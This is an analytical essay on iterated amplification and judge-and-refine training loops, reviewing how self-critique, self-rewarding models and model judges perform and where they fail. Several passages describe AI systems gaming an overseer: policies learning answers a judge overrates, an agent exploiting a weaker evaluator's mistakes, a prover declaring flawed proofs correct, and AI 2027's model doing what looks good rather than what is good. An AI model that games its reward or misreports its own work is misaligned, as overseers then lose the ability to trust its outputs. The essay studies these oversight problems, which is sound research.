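Christiano has defined the scheme much more broadly, calling iterated amplification "a very general framework" in an online comment. One piece of the framework is a procedure that makes an agent more capable, and the other is a procedure that uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent. The main candidates for the first piece involve breaking tasks down. He said the human "isn't really an essential part", because the process might start instead from a simple core of corrigible reasoning, which leaves people able to correct the system. He thought it quite likely that training methods would take this form even if nobody read his work.

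The 2018 paper gives this reading some support. Christiano and colleagues treat which tasks to use, how to build the amplified system and how X learns from it as separate design decisions. They chose delegation and supervised learning "in this article", but wrote that Amplify^H(X) could instead define a reward for X to maximise. So using reinforcement learning does not by itself exclude a loop from the scheme when a model-assisted judge supplies the reward.

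The forum post *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* argues that the scheme doesn't require splitting questions into quick subproblems. The background to this argument is the failure of Ought, a research organisation, to answer hard questions by splitting them up, which left many people pessimistic. If splitting is optional, that failure doesn't settle whether the scheme can work. But dropping it also removes one reason to expect amplification to be safe, which was that each copy does only a small, ordinary job.

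Other forum writers go further. One generalises the scheme to any use of AI that strengthens the training signal for AI, and counts Constitutional AI and CriticGPT (an OpenAI model that finds mistakes in another model's code) as examples. Another suggests thinking of a language model as a simulated human. Training the model on the conclusions of its own reasoning would then resemble training a new model on the conclusions of simulated people, which is close to Christiano's idea. How close depends on how faithfully the model simulates a person's values as well as their reasoning.

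Such a broad definition includes too much. The writer who counts Constitutional AI also says that using AI to train AI isn't a notable invention and would happen by default. Even ordinary training with human feedback might qualify, because its reward comes from a model that has learned human preferences, as Bai and colleagues point out in the Constitutional AI paper. Oscar Davies, a critic of AI forecasts, quotes their passage in *Mistakes in AI 2027 part 2*, but he prefers to call such training "humans training AI, via a degree of removal". Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems could qualify too, since the model works out answers slowly and then learns to reach them faster.

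Christiano's version is narrower than that. He says, for instance, that debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, doesn't obviously fit it, though he expects the two approaches to succeed or fail together. He also attached three hopes to the framework: that amplification preserves alignment, that distillation preserves alignment, and that amplification produces experts smart enough for distillation to do so. A loop can include both amplification and distillation without fulfilling any of these hopes.

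He introduced the framework mostly as a tool for analysis, because it divides one hard problem into two that look easier, and he expected at least one of them to contain nearly all of the difficulty. The broad definition is reasonable for that purpose. It identifies what someone would have to establish about a judge-and-refine loop, but it gives no reason to think the loop is safe.

### Deep Cogito

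The company Deep Cogito says that it trains its models by iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on Llama and Qwen base models. It describes amplification as "subroutines that usually involve more computation", and a footnote compares these to chain-of-thought reasoning, answer verification and sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the gains into the model's parameters.

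The announcement gives few other details of the procedure. It doesn't give the number of rounds, the training questions or the method of selecting good answers. The last omission matters most because Deep Cogito says it uses the procedure in all domains, including those without checkable answers. Readers can't tell whether a person, a model or a fixed rule selects the essays or advice worth learning from.

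Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), which introduced four more models of 70 to 671 billion parameters, gives a little more detail. The company wanted a model to guess where its reasoning would lead without carrying it out. It says that distilling without the chains of thought doesn't help with this and that it needed a different approach, which it doesn't explain. According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the model produces reasoning chains during training and then trains on its intermediate thoughts. The largest model also received a training signal on the reasoning itself, to discourage it from wandering. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* calls this process supervision.

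The published results measure capability. Deep Cogito reports that its 671-billion-parameter model matched the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 with reasoning chains 60 per cent shorter, and that its eight models together cost less than $3.5 million. That sum included the cost of producing both human and synthetic data, so people contributed some of the data. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of the method, because the other companies' models also differ in their data and much else. For example, Deep Cogito attributes its lead in tool calling mostly to the Llama models' lack of proper training for it.

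Outsiders can't easily find the missing details. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code, peer-reviewed paper or datasheet for Cogito v2.1, and it describes the model card as mainly usage information. The model is also a fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek base model (The Decoder, *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek model*), so some of its ability predates Deep Cogito's training.

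Deep Cogito calls the method an "alignment strategy" in its first announcement and in the model card for the 14-billion-parameter version. Neither document reports any test of the models' aims or conduct. The second announcement says that developers need techniques that can reliably supervise systems much smarter than humans, but it doesn't offer one.

Deep Cogito's main complaint about ordinary training is that it limits a model to the intelligence of its overseers. Christiano wanted to remove the same limit, but by giving a human overseer better and better assistants. Deep Cogito wants capability to depend on computing power and the training process, and treats the overseer mainly as a limit. But an overseer also supplies acceptable aims, and the company doesn't explain in its announcements what would supply them instead.

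### SAGE-32B and its outside teacher

*SAGE-32B* (Jha, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) uses the abbreviation IDA for "Iterative Distillation" and compares its approach to the supervision techniques of the 2018 paper. SAGE-32B is a 32-billion-parameter model for tasks that involve planning and using software tools. It first learned from 5 million examples of a DeepSeek model working through such tasks.

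In the next stage, SAGE attempts a task itself. If it succeeds, the program stores the attempt as a good example. If it fails, the teacher model writes a critique and then a corrected attempt. The program stores the teacher's correction as a good example and SAGE's failed attempt, with the critique, as a bad one. DPO then trains SAGE to favour the good examples. Success or failure in the task environment provides an external objective.

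This loop has critiques, revisions and repeated passes, but it doesn't amplify the model being trained. The extra ability comes from a different, stronger teacher model. In Christiano's scheme, the teacher improves between rounds because it contains copies of the model. SAGE's teacher would be no better in a second round than in the first, and the teacher's aims come from another company's training. Jha and colleagues even used another model to write examples of self-correction, prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro to plant a mistake in its reasoning, continue for a step and then write as if it had just noticed the mistake.

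A stronger teacher also makes the results hard to interpret. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) argues that most self-improvement loops include such a teacher, which limits the possible gain and makes it hard to tell whether the loop itself contributed. Jha and colleagues report that SAGE completed 64.2 per cent of a set of command-line tasks with IDA training and 48.0 per cent without it. That difference combines the benefit of the loop with the benefit of learning from DeepSeek.

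SAGE does amplify itself when it answers questions. On a mathematics benchmark, its accuracy is 78.9 per cent with a single answer and 91.8 per cent when it generates 32 answers and selects among them with the help of an internal consistency check. Training SAGE on the selected answers would be much closer to the scheme, but the published procedure doesn't include that step.

The safety measures are also separate from Christiano's argument. The program labels any attempt containing a dangerous command as a bad example, and a further DPO stage teaches SAGE to refuse unsafe requests. Otherwise, SAGE will run any command its sandbox permits, which Jha and colleagues describe as "shifting the safety burden to the environment isolation layer".

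### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional company makes a breakthrough in iterated distillation and amplification in March 2027. Amplification means letting a model think for longer, use tools or work with other copies, then keeping only the best results. Distillation uses reinforcement learning to train the model on those results. In the scenario, early versions had worked for years on mathematics and code, which have correct answers. The breakthrough comes when models become good enough at verifying "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work.

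The scenario uses the broad definition without Christiano's three hopes and treats the method purely as a source of capability. The company starts aligning the new model a month later, using other techniques, and ends up with a model that does what looks good to the company "as opposed to what is actually good".

In *The AI 2027 report is not backed up by evidence*, Davies objects to the scenario's use of sources. The scenario links to the 2018 paper to support its statement that self-improvement for general intelligence "had seen minor successes before", but that paper tested only algorithmic tasks and left real-world ones to future work. Davies sees no evidence for the step from checkable tasks to subjective ones.

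One commenter replied that Davies had misread the link, which was meant to support a claim about past successes, not the forecast about subjective tasks. Davies answered that five narrow algorithmic tasks still have nothing to do with general intelligence. Others said that a forecast is necessarily speculative and that anyone could test this one by waiting. A reader of *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports*, a second version of the post, guessed that the scenario's wording was clumsy and meant that a better version of the 2018 work would exist by 2027.

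Davies is right about the citation, because a program that finds the shortest path through a network isn't a minor success in general intelligence. The first commenter is also right that a poor citation for a claim about the past doesn't refute a prediction. But the scenario's box on the method offers little evidence for the most important step, from checking a mathematical answer to judging the quality of someone's work.

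Davies also says that the theory has had little success outside narrow algorithmic tasks. Whether he is right depends on how the scheme is defined. If it requires a person to coordinate copies of the model, he is probably right. If any amplifier and distiller count, Constitutional AI was already an example in 2022, and Moonshot has since had K2 judge its own creative writing. But Constitutional AI ran for only one round, and Moonshot hasn't published the effect of K2's self-judging, so neither is evidence for the large, repeated gains on subjective tasks that the scenario predicts.

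## Does critique and revision keep producing better answers?

Critique and revision often help at first, but the gains tend to shrink within a few rounds unless an outside check, such as known answers or expert grades, keeps the judge accurate. For Christiano's scheme to work, every round must improve the answers by more than distillation worsens them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write this requirement as an inequality. Their loop is a form of expert iteration in which a judge filters the model's answers. J(f) is the average quality of model f's answers, and the gap is how much the filtering raises that average:

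```
J(next model) − J(current model) ≥ gap − ε
```

The last term, ε, is the quality lost when the model learns to imitate the filtered answers. Researchers often find that this loss is small, so whether a round is worth running depends mostly on the generation-verification gap, which exists only if the judge can recognise better answers than the model usually writes. Revision can produce answers that the model would rarely write at the first attempt, but something still has to tell the better versions from the worse.

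### Why judging can be easier than producing

Checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving one, because the checker only has to look for repeated numbers. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that fiction is similar, since a writer has to find a good story among a vast number of possible ones, while a reader only has to compare the stories on offer. They had two small Qwen3 models each write several stories per prompt and choose a favourite from its own stories through pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, even when the Qwen3 model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model.

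A model can even learn to judge something it can't produce. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), one experiment trained models to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point in a network once. The models learned to check such routes accurately but still couldn't generate them.

However, even if checking a solution is easier in theory than finding one, it may still be too hard for a particular model. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 small Sudoku puzzles, and only the largest gained from checking their own solutions. Filtering solutions this way raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent, while the 7-billion-parameter version stayed at about 2 per cent. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included plenty of examples of checking mathematics, but not of checking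 Sudoku.

Filtering helps less on factual questions, because a model that doesn't know who won a prize probably won't recognise the right name either. On a set of trivia questions, filtering changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point. However, in controlled experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a reliable gap between producing an answer and recognising it, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact during training.

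### How the gap closes

In a hypothetical example, a model revises 100 answers, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time decides whether to accept each revision.

| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions that improve the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Revisions that make it worse | 30 | 40 |
| Revisions that leave it unchanged | 30 | 50 |
| Improvements the judge accepts | 32 | 8 |
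| Regressions the judge accepts | 6 | 8 |
| Net gain with the judge | 26 | 0 |
| Net gain if every revision is accepted | 10 | −30 |

The judge is as accurate in the later round as in the early one, but the gain disappears because there are now four harmful revisions for every helpful one. The judge's occasional mistakes on the harmful revisions cancel out its successes. To produce any gain, its accuracy must exceed the number of harmful revisions divided by the number of harmful and helpful revisions combined. That threshold is 43 per cent in the early round, low enough that choosing at random would produce a gain, but 80 per cent in the later one. The later round still replaces 16 answers, so the loop would appear to be working.

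The balance of helpful and harmful revisions can shift simply because better answers leave fewer errors to fix and more correct work to break. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models this with the chance that a right answer survives a revision and the chance that a wrong one gets corrected. If both rates stay constant, accuracy approaches a fixed limit. For example, a model that keeps 90 per cent of its right answers and corrects 20 per cent of its wrong ones will settle at about 67 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy rises with each revision if it starts at 50 per cent, but falls if it starts at 80 per cent.

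The remaining mistakes also become harder to see. When Song and colleagues varied the writer and the judge separately, the gap grew with a more capable judge and shrank with a more capable writer. A loop that improves only the writer therefore shrinks the gap it depends on. The example's 80 per cent figure for the judge is probably too high for later rounds, since subtle regressions are harder to spot than obvious ones.

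Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on grade-school mathematics problems, with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters judging their own answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate across model sizes. Part of the smaller models' first-round improvement came from learning the required answer format, which has little to do with judging.

The loop also made the models' answers less varied. Single attempts became more accurate, but when a model had many attempts at a question, it was less likely than before to get at least one right. Song and colleagues think the judge may have rejected rare correct answers, so that the model converged on wrong ones. That would make it harder to improve the model in later rounds, because filtering can't select correct answers the model no longer produces.

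### Revision without a judge

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when every revision is kept, as in the critique stage of Constitutional AI. They tested six models from 2024 on eight sets of questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and science. Each model answered a question, criticised its own answer and then revised it.

| Model | First answer correct (%) | Corrected answer correct (%) |
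|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 |

Five of the six models did worse after criticising themselves. They typically corrected fewer than 5 per cent of their wrong answers and often changed more than 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. Over further rounds, critique became steadily less effective for Llama, Mistral and the mathematical Qwen model, but not for the general Qwen model or o1-mini.

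The exception, o1-mini, was the only one of the six models trained to reason at length before answering. Most leading models now do this, so the other five results probably understate what current models can gain. But some of o1-mini's corrections may have fixed formatting slips instead of reasoning, since its first answers on ARC-Challenge, a fairly easy set, were right only 68 per cent of the time, while every other model scored above 86 per cent. It also lost 28 points on a set of science and engineering questions.

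The models did better when critiquing other models' answers than their own. Tang and colleagues chose the other models' answers so that about half were right, and average accuracy after critique and correction was between 55 and 66 per cent. A separate critic may not share the writer's blind spots. But starting from about 50 per cent also leaves more mistakes to fix, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

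### Gains that depend on known answers

Criticism from a weaker model can improve a stronger model's answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-4 criticised the answers of a 14-billion-parameter version, which then revised them. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as word limits, the larger model's accuracy rose from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent. A small model can probably detect that an answer has ignored an instruction, but its criticism is less useful on a chemistry question it can't solve. In a similar test on competition mathematics, a weaker critic helped a Qwen3 model solve two more problems out of 60.

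Jin and colleagues took critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on other answers to the same question. On GPQA, these critiques lowered the share of questions that the larger model got right at least once in four attempts, from 74.8 per cent without any critique to 68.2 per cent. On IFEval, they raised the score from 72.3 to 81.6 per cent, which suggests that much of the IFEval gain came from a second look at the answer. Jin and colleagues didn't test the model revising without a critique, which would have settled the question.

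They then trained the model to benefit from the critiques without seeing them. In each epoch (a pass through the training questions), the current model answers, the weak critic responds, and the model revises. The program keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant. The model then learns to predict, without the critique, what it would have predicted with it. Each epoch corresponds to a round in Christiano's scheme, since the updated model writes the next set of answers.

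On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent over two epochs. It had already reached 68.1 during the first epoch, so the second added less than a point to the best result. The GPQA experiment used smaller Qwen3 models and ran for ten epochs. Accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent in the sixth epoch and fell back to 39.3 in the last. The peak amounts to five or six more correct answers. It probably exaggerates the gain, because Jin and colleagues found it by testing every epoch on the same questions.

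The known answers keep the program from training on a critique that led to a wrong answer, which is the mistake that cancels the gain in the worked example. They also mean that the weak critic has to supply advice but doesn't have to assess whether it worked. Jin and colleagues present the method as a way for weak supervisors to oversee stronger models, but this filter wouldn't be available on tasks that nobody can grade.

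In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) also use known answers, but they train only the critic, not the model that writes and revises. They first rewarded the critic whenever a revised answer was right, but it rarely got the writer to fix its mistakes. When they gave a larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic pushed for changes that spoiled good answers. Neither reward taught the critic to tell reliably whether the original answer was correct.

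Their solution trains the critic in two stages. The critic first learns to give correct verdicts on the original answers, then learns to write critiques that lead to correct revisions, while still being rewarded for its verdicts. They ran both stages twice with Qwen2.5-3B on a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Critic | Final answers correct (%) | Verdicts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – |
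| Before reinforcement learning | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| After the first iteration | 48.6 | 82.8 |
| After the second iteration | 51.0 | 86.5 |

The second iteration added 2.4 points, after the first had added 4.4. This was an easier test than a full judge-and-refine loop because the writer's first attempts never improved, so the critic was looking for the same kinds of mistakes in both iterations. The gains Xi and colleagues report are evidence that known answers can keep improving a critic, but they don't show whether a critic can keep up with a writer that is also improving.

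### Gains that depend on a judge alone

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential training loop in which a model judged its own answers. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times, out of five. The researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the updated model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

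Later in the year, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method with the smaller Llama 3 8B. It also tested a version in which the model compared its own judgements and was trained to produce better ones. The table gives each model's AlpacaEval 2.0 score, measured against GPT-4 Turbo. The Llama 3 scores are adjusted for answer length.

| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
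|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | – | – |
| Same method, Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3 8B with judge training | 22.9 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Yuan and colleagues call their starting point the first iteration, so their three iterations include only two rounds of self-judging. Most encouragingly, the model got better at judging as well as writing, even though the new training data contained no further examples of grading. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7 per cent to 80.4 and then 81.7.

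Some of the gain in answer quality may reflect length, because the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds and model judges tend to favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and preferred the later models. Mathematics and reasoning improved little, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent. The researchers concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge, and they expected the effect to level off in practice.

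With Llama 3, the gains leveled off when the model learned only from its own grades, and the fourth round added just 0.6 points. That round added 4.0 points when the judge was trained as well, but four rounds are too few to tell whether this only postponed the plateau. Answer length hardly changed in either version. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a comparison in which a self-judging loop did worse, with another Llama 3 model's score rising from 20.3 to 21.8 in the second round and then dropping to 16.9 in the third. The researchers suspected that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop.

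*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of repeated rounds, proving that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. In this theory, the reward for an answer is the log probability the model already gives it, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model graded its answers. A round counts as a failure when the model gives its most probable answer a probability of one half or less, so a model that confidently repeats a wrong answer would count as a success. The proof explains why such a loop can become stable and consistent, but it doesn't show that the answers become correct.

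Motwani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a policy can keep improving for longer with only a model as judge. A frozen copy of the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compares the policy's stories in pairs. Training starts with one criterion for a good story and adds another every 100 steps. Each new criterion gets half the weight in the reward, and the earlier ones share the rest. The policy therefore has less time to learn tricks that satisfy one fixed standard.

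With a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the trained model's win rate against the original levelled off at about 55 to 65 per cent within a few hundred steps, even though the reward kept rising. With the changing criteria and pairwise comparisons, the win rate was still rising after 1,000 steps and reached about 75 per cent by step 1,300. GPT-5.2 judged those comparisons, but human readers also preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5 per cent of the time, so the gain is hard to attribute to bias in the AI judge alone.

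This was one long run of reinforcement learning, and the improved policy never became the judge, so it is weak evidence that a loop could continue through many rounds of amplification and distillation. It does suggest that a fixed standard, and not only the judge's limits, can cause a plateau. However, Motwani and colleagues' procedure adds criteria from a finite list and stops when it reaches the end.

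### Using more computation on the judge

The majority voting used in reliability amplification can also make a judge more accurate, if the judge is right more often than not. In the worked example, a vote among three independent verdicts would raise the judge's accuracy from 80 to 89.6 per cent. In the later round, the judge would accept 9.0 improvements and 4.2 regressions, a net gain of 4.8 answers instead of none.

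In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how well a combination of critics and repeated comparisons can pick a correct answer from several attempts. On a set of real software problems, GPT-5.4 nano succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with a single attempt. When it made eight attempts, at least one was correct for 79.0 per cent of the problems. The judges picked a correct attempt for 76.4 per cent of the problems without seeing the tests that decided success, which recovered 9.4 of the 12 percentage points available.

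With another model, giving the judge more of the surrounding code also helped, and it recovered 40 per cent of the available gain instead of 24. But Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found that a judge with the wrong preferences could make the results worse. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise attributes search's disappointing returns on harder problems to mistakes by the model that checks the steps.

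The Chinese company DeepSeek went further by training a better judge on the results of this extra checking. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, where a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Mathematicians first graded a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier, acting as the judge, learned to predict the grades and describe any faults. Because it could predict the right grade while reporting faults that didn't exist, the mathematicians also graded its critiques, and another model learned to check whether the reported faults were real.

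The verifier's grades then served as the reward for the model that wrote the proofs. That model often declared its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. About a quarter of its reward therefore depended on assessing its own work accurately, so it received more reward for reporting a mistake than for hiding one.

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and grading enough new proofs by hand would have been slow. Shao and colleagues instead had the verifier examine each new proof many times, and had other model calls vote on whether each reported fault was real. If the vote upheld enough of the reports with the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no reported fault was confirmed, it received full marks. They discarded uncertain cases or sent them to a mathematician. They then trained the next verifier on the resulting grades,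 so that it could learn to do in one attempt what had previously taken many.

This comes close to applying Christiano's scheme to the judge. Many calls to the current verifier produce better grades than one call, and training passes the improvement on to the next verifier. In the last two iterations, the automatic process completely replaced human grading, and Shao and colleagues report that its grades agreed well with experts' grades.

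The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded these proofs, not the system's own verifier. But the system used a large search, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 checks of each proof. The competition results are also only for the final model, so they don't show how much each new verifier improved the system.

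DeepSeek's loop depends partly on an external objective. It had no answer key for the later proofs, but it started from expert grades, and a second reader can usually confirm a fault in a proof. With a short story or a plan for a transit system, two competent readers may disagree about whether a fault exists, and more checking wouldn't necessarily settle it.

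## Can a model judge take the overseer's place?

A model judge can do part of the overseer's work. Judges often agree with experts about ordinary answers, but a policy trained against a judge soon learns to write answers that the judge overrates. New feedback from a more capable expert can correct the judge, but few of the loops described so far include such an expert.

### What the scheme asks of its overseer

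Christiano's safety argument relies on an overseer that has acceptable aims, is more capable than the policy it trains, and has enough information to see why the policy gave a particular answer. The human, H, supplies the aims, and copies of the model add capability. By working through the subquestions, H and the copies learn what a good answer should be based on.

A judge gets its standard from a prompt or a list of principles. Where these don't settle a question, it relies on preferences it acquired in training, as Moonshot allowed K2 to do with most of its rubrics. Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes amplification as an interactive process that people direct. A fixed rubric, by contrast, stays the same when the policy finds a new way to get high scores from the judge.

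Most judges are not much more capable than the policy either. K2 judged its own answers, as did Yuan and colleagues' model, and Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original policy. Reward models are often smaller than the policy because they have to score every answer it writes. Even where judging is easier than writing, the judge has to improve as the policy does.

An overseer may lack the information it needs to judge an agent's work, even if it is more capable than the agent. In *Informed oversight*, jessicat (2016) imagines a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A. B wants A to maximise the true value of its output, but can only reward A according to an estimate of that value. If the estimate is efficient relative to A, meaning that A can't predict where B will be wrong, A does best by producing output with high true value. Otherwise A may get more reward by exploiting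 B's mistakes.

In the earlier ibuprofen answer, a model might name ACE inhibitors and diuretics because it has worked out how ibuprofen affects the kidneys, or because judges tend to reward lists of drug names. Either process could produce the same sentence, but they would lead to different answers about a less familiar drug. Many judges, including the one OpenAI used in reinforcement learning for deliberative alignment, are given only the question and the finished answer, so they can't tell which process produced it.

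### Favouring familiar answers

Models tend to overrate their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, even when the judge was a model whose answers rarely came first. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias, so rubrics probably weren't restraining it. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8 per cent, so hiding the names offers no real protection. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also finds self-preference in every judge it tested, all of them models that process images, and some evidence that Qwen models favour one another.

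The size of the bias is harder to establish. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, so a fair measure needs an independent estimate of quality. The bias also differs between judges, ranging from −38 to +90 per cent on one set of questions in *UDA* (2025), where a negative figure means that the judge underrated its own answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated bias from quality by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Models from four families compared answers from all four, though no judge graded its own answers. Answers from the Yi family received 49.7 per cent of the available support when a Yi model judged them, but 42.1 per cent on average from the other judges. Looking only at the Yi judge's scores would have missed this bias, because it gave its own family's answers about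 as much support as the other families' answers, even though Yi's were the weakest.

All four families showed this kind of preference, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The effect didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human ratings of quality, but it shrank by 61 per cent when they accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge. Judges assigned answers from their own family about twice the probability, per word fragment, that they assigned answers from other families. This is only a statistical association, but it suggests that judges' preferences partly reflect familiarity rather than quality.

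In most judge-and-refine loops, the same policy writes both of the answers being compared, so a judge's preference for a particular author can't affect which one it chooses. But a judge that prefers familiar text could still tend to choose the answer more typical of the model, and training would then strengthen habits the model already had. That would fit Song and colleagues' suspicion that their judge rejected rare correct answers.

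A judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem, because models from different families can still resemble each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers, then had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge favoured models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama 3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, by 51 to 41 per cent.

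### Errors in common

Mistakes that the judge shares with the policy harm training more than the judge's random mistakes do, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of answers. Shared mistakes push the policy in the same direction every time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct, and underestimated stronger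 models, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. This is one reason an overseer needs to do better than the policy.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) calculated in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* how much a judge's mistakes reduce the gain from using one. In their setup, a model keeps writing answers until the judge accepts one. If the model can keep trying for as long as necessary, the gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct.

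Suppose the model gets 60 out of 100 answers right and the judge accepts 54 of those. If it also accepts 28 of the 40 wrong answers, 66 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of only 6 percentage points. A second judge that accepts the same 54 correct answers but only 12 wrong ones raises the share to 82 per cent, a gain of 22 points.

Across 37 models and nine sets of questions, the gain from using a model as a judge was smallest when the model checked its own answers and largest when the judge came from another family. The more alike the writer and judge were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Training Qwen models to reason made them better judges of other families' work but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models gain little from an extra check because they already check themselves while answering. Qwen3 checked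 itself in 96 per cent of its answers, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for older Llama and Qwen models.

The same problem can persist through repeated revision. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images. As judges, the models accepted 71 per cent of wrong answers. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's mistakes were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. When the judge's verdicts served as feedback over five rounds, 67 to 96 per cent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted, and at most 6 per cent were corrected.

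Hiding the first answer and asking the model to start again didn't help much, since the model repeated the same or a compatible mistake 79 per cent of the time. A more successful method, closer to Christiano's division of labour, has the model produce a rival answer and identify a visible detail that would distinguish the two. A fresh copy then examines the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and the program keeps the first answer only if the observation supports it. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that simply judged independently of the first answer. Medical images suit this approach because a small visible detail often decides the question, but an essay may have no such detail.

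Developers can also ask several judges to vote. Earlier calculations of the benefit of voting assumed that judges err independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested that assumption on pairs of answers with a known better answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong on 8 per cent of pairs would both be wrong on about 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent, but on almost 5 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

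The researchers use a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

```
effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

By this measure, the three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten smaller judges, with a correlation of 0.21, is equivalent to about 3.5. The formula doesn't measure accuracy, and the three leading models still reached the right verdict by majority vote 93 per cent of the time. But on answer pairs from a safety training dataset, they were individually right only 71 per cent of the time on average, and voting lowered this to 68 per cent. Adding weaker judges brought in more independent information and raised the vote's accuracy to 71 per cent, which is still far from reliable.

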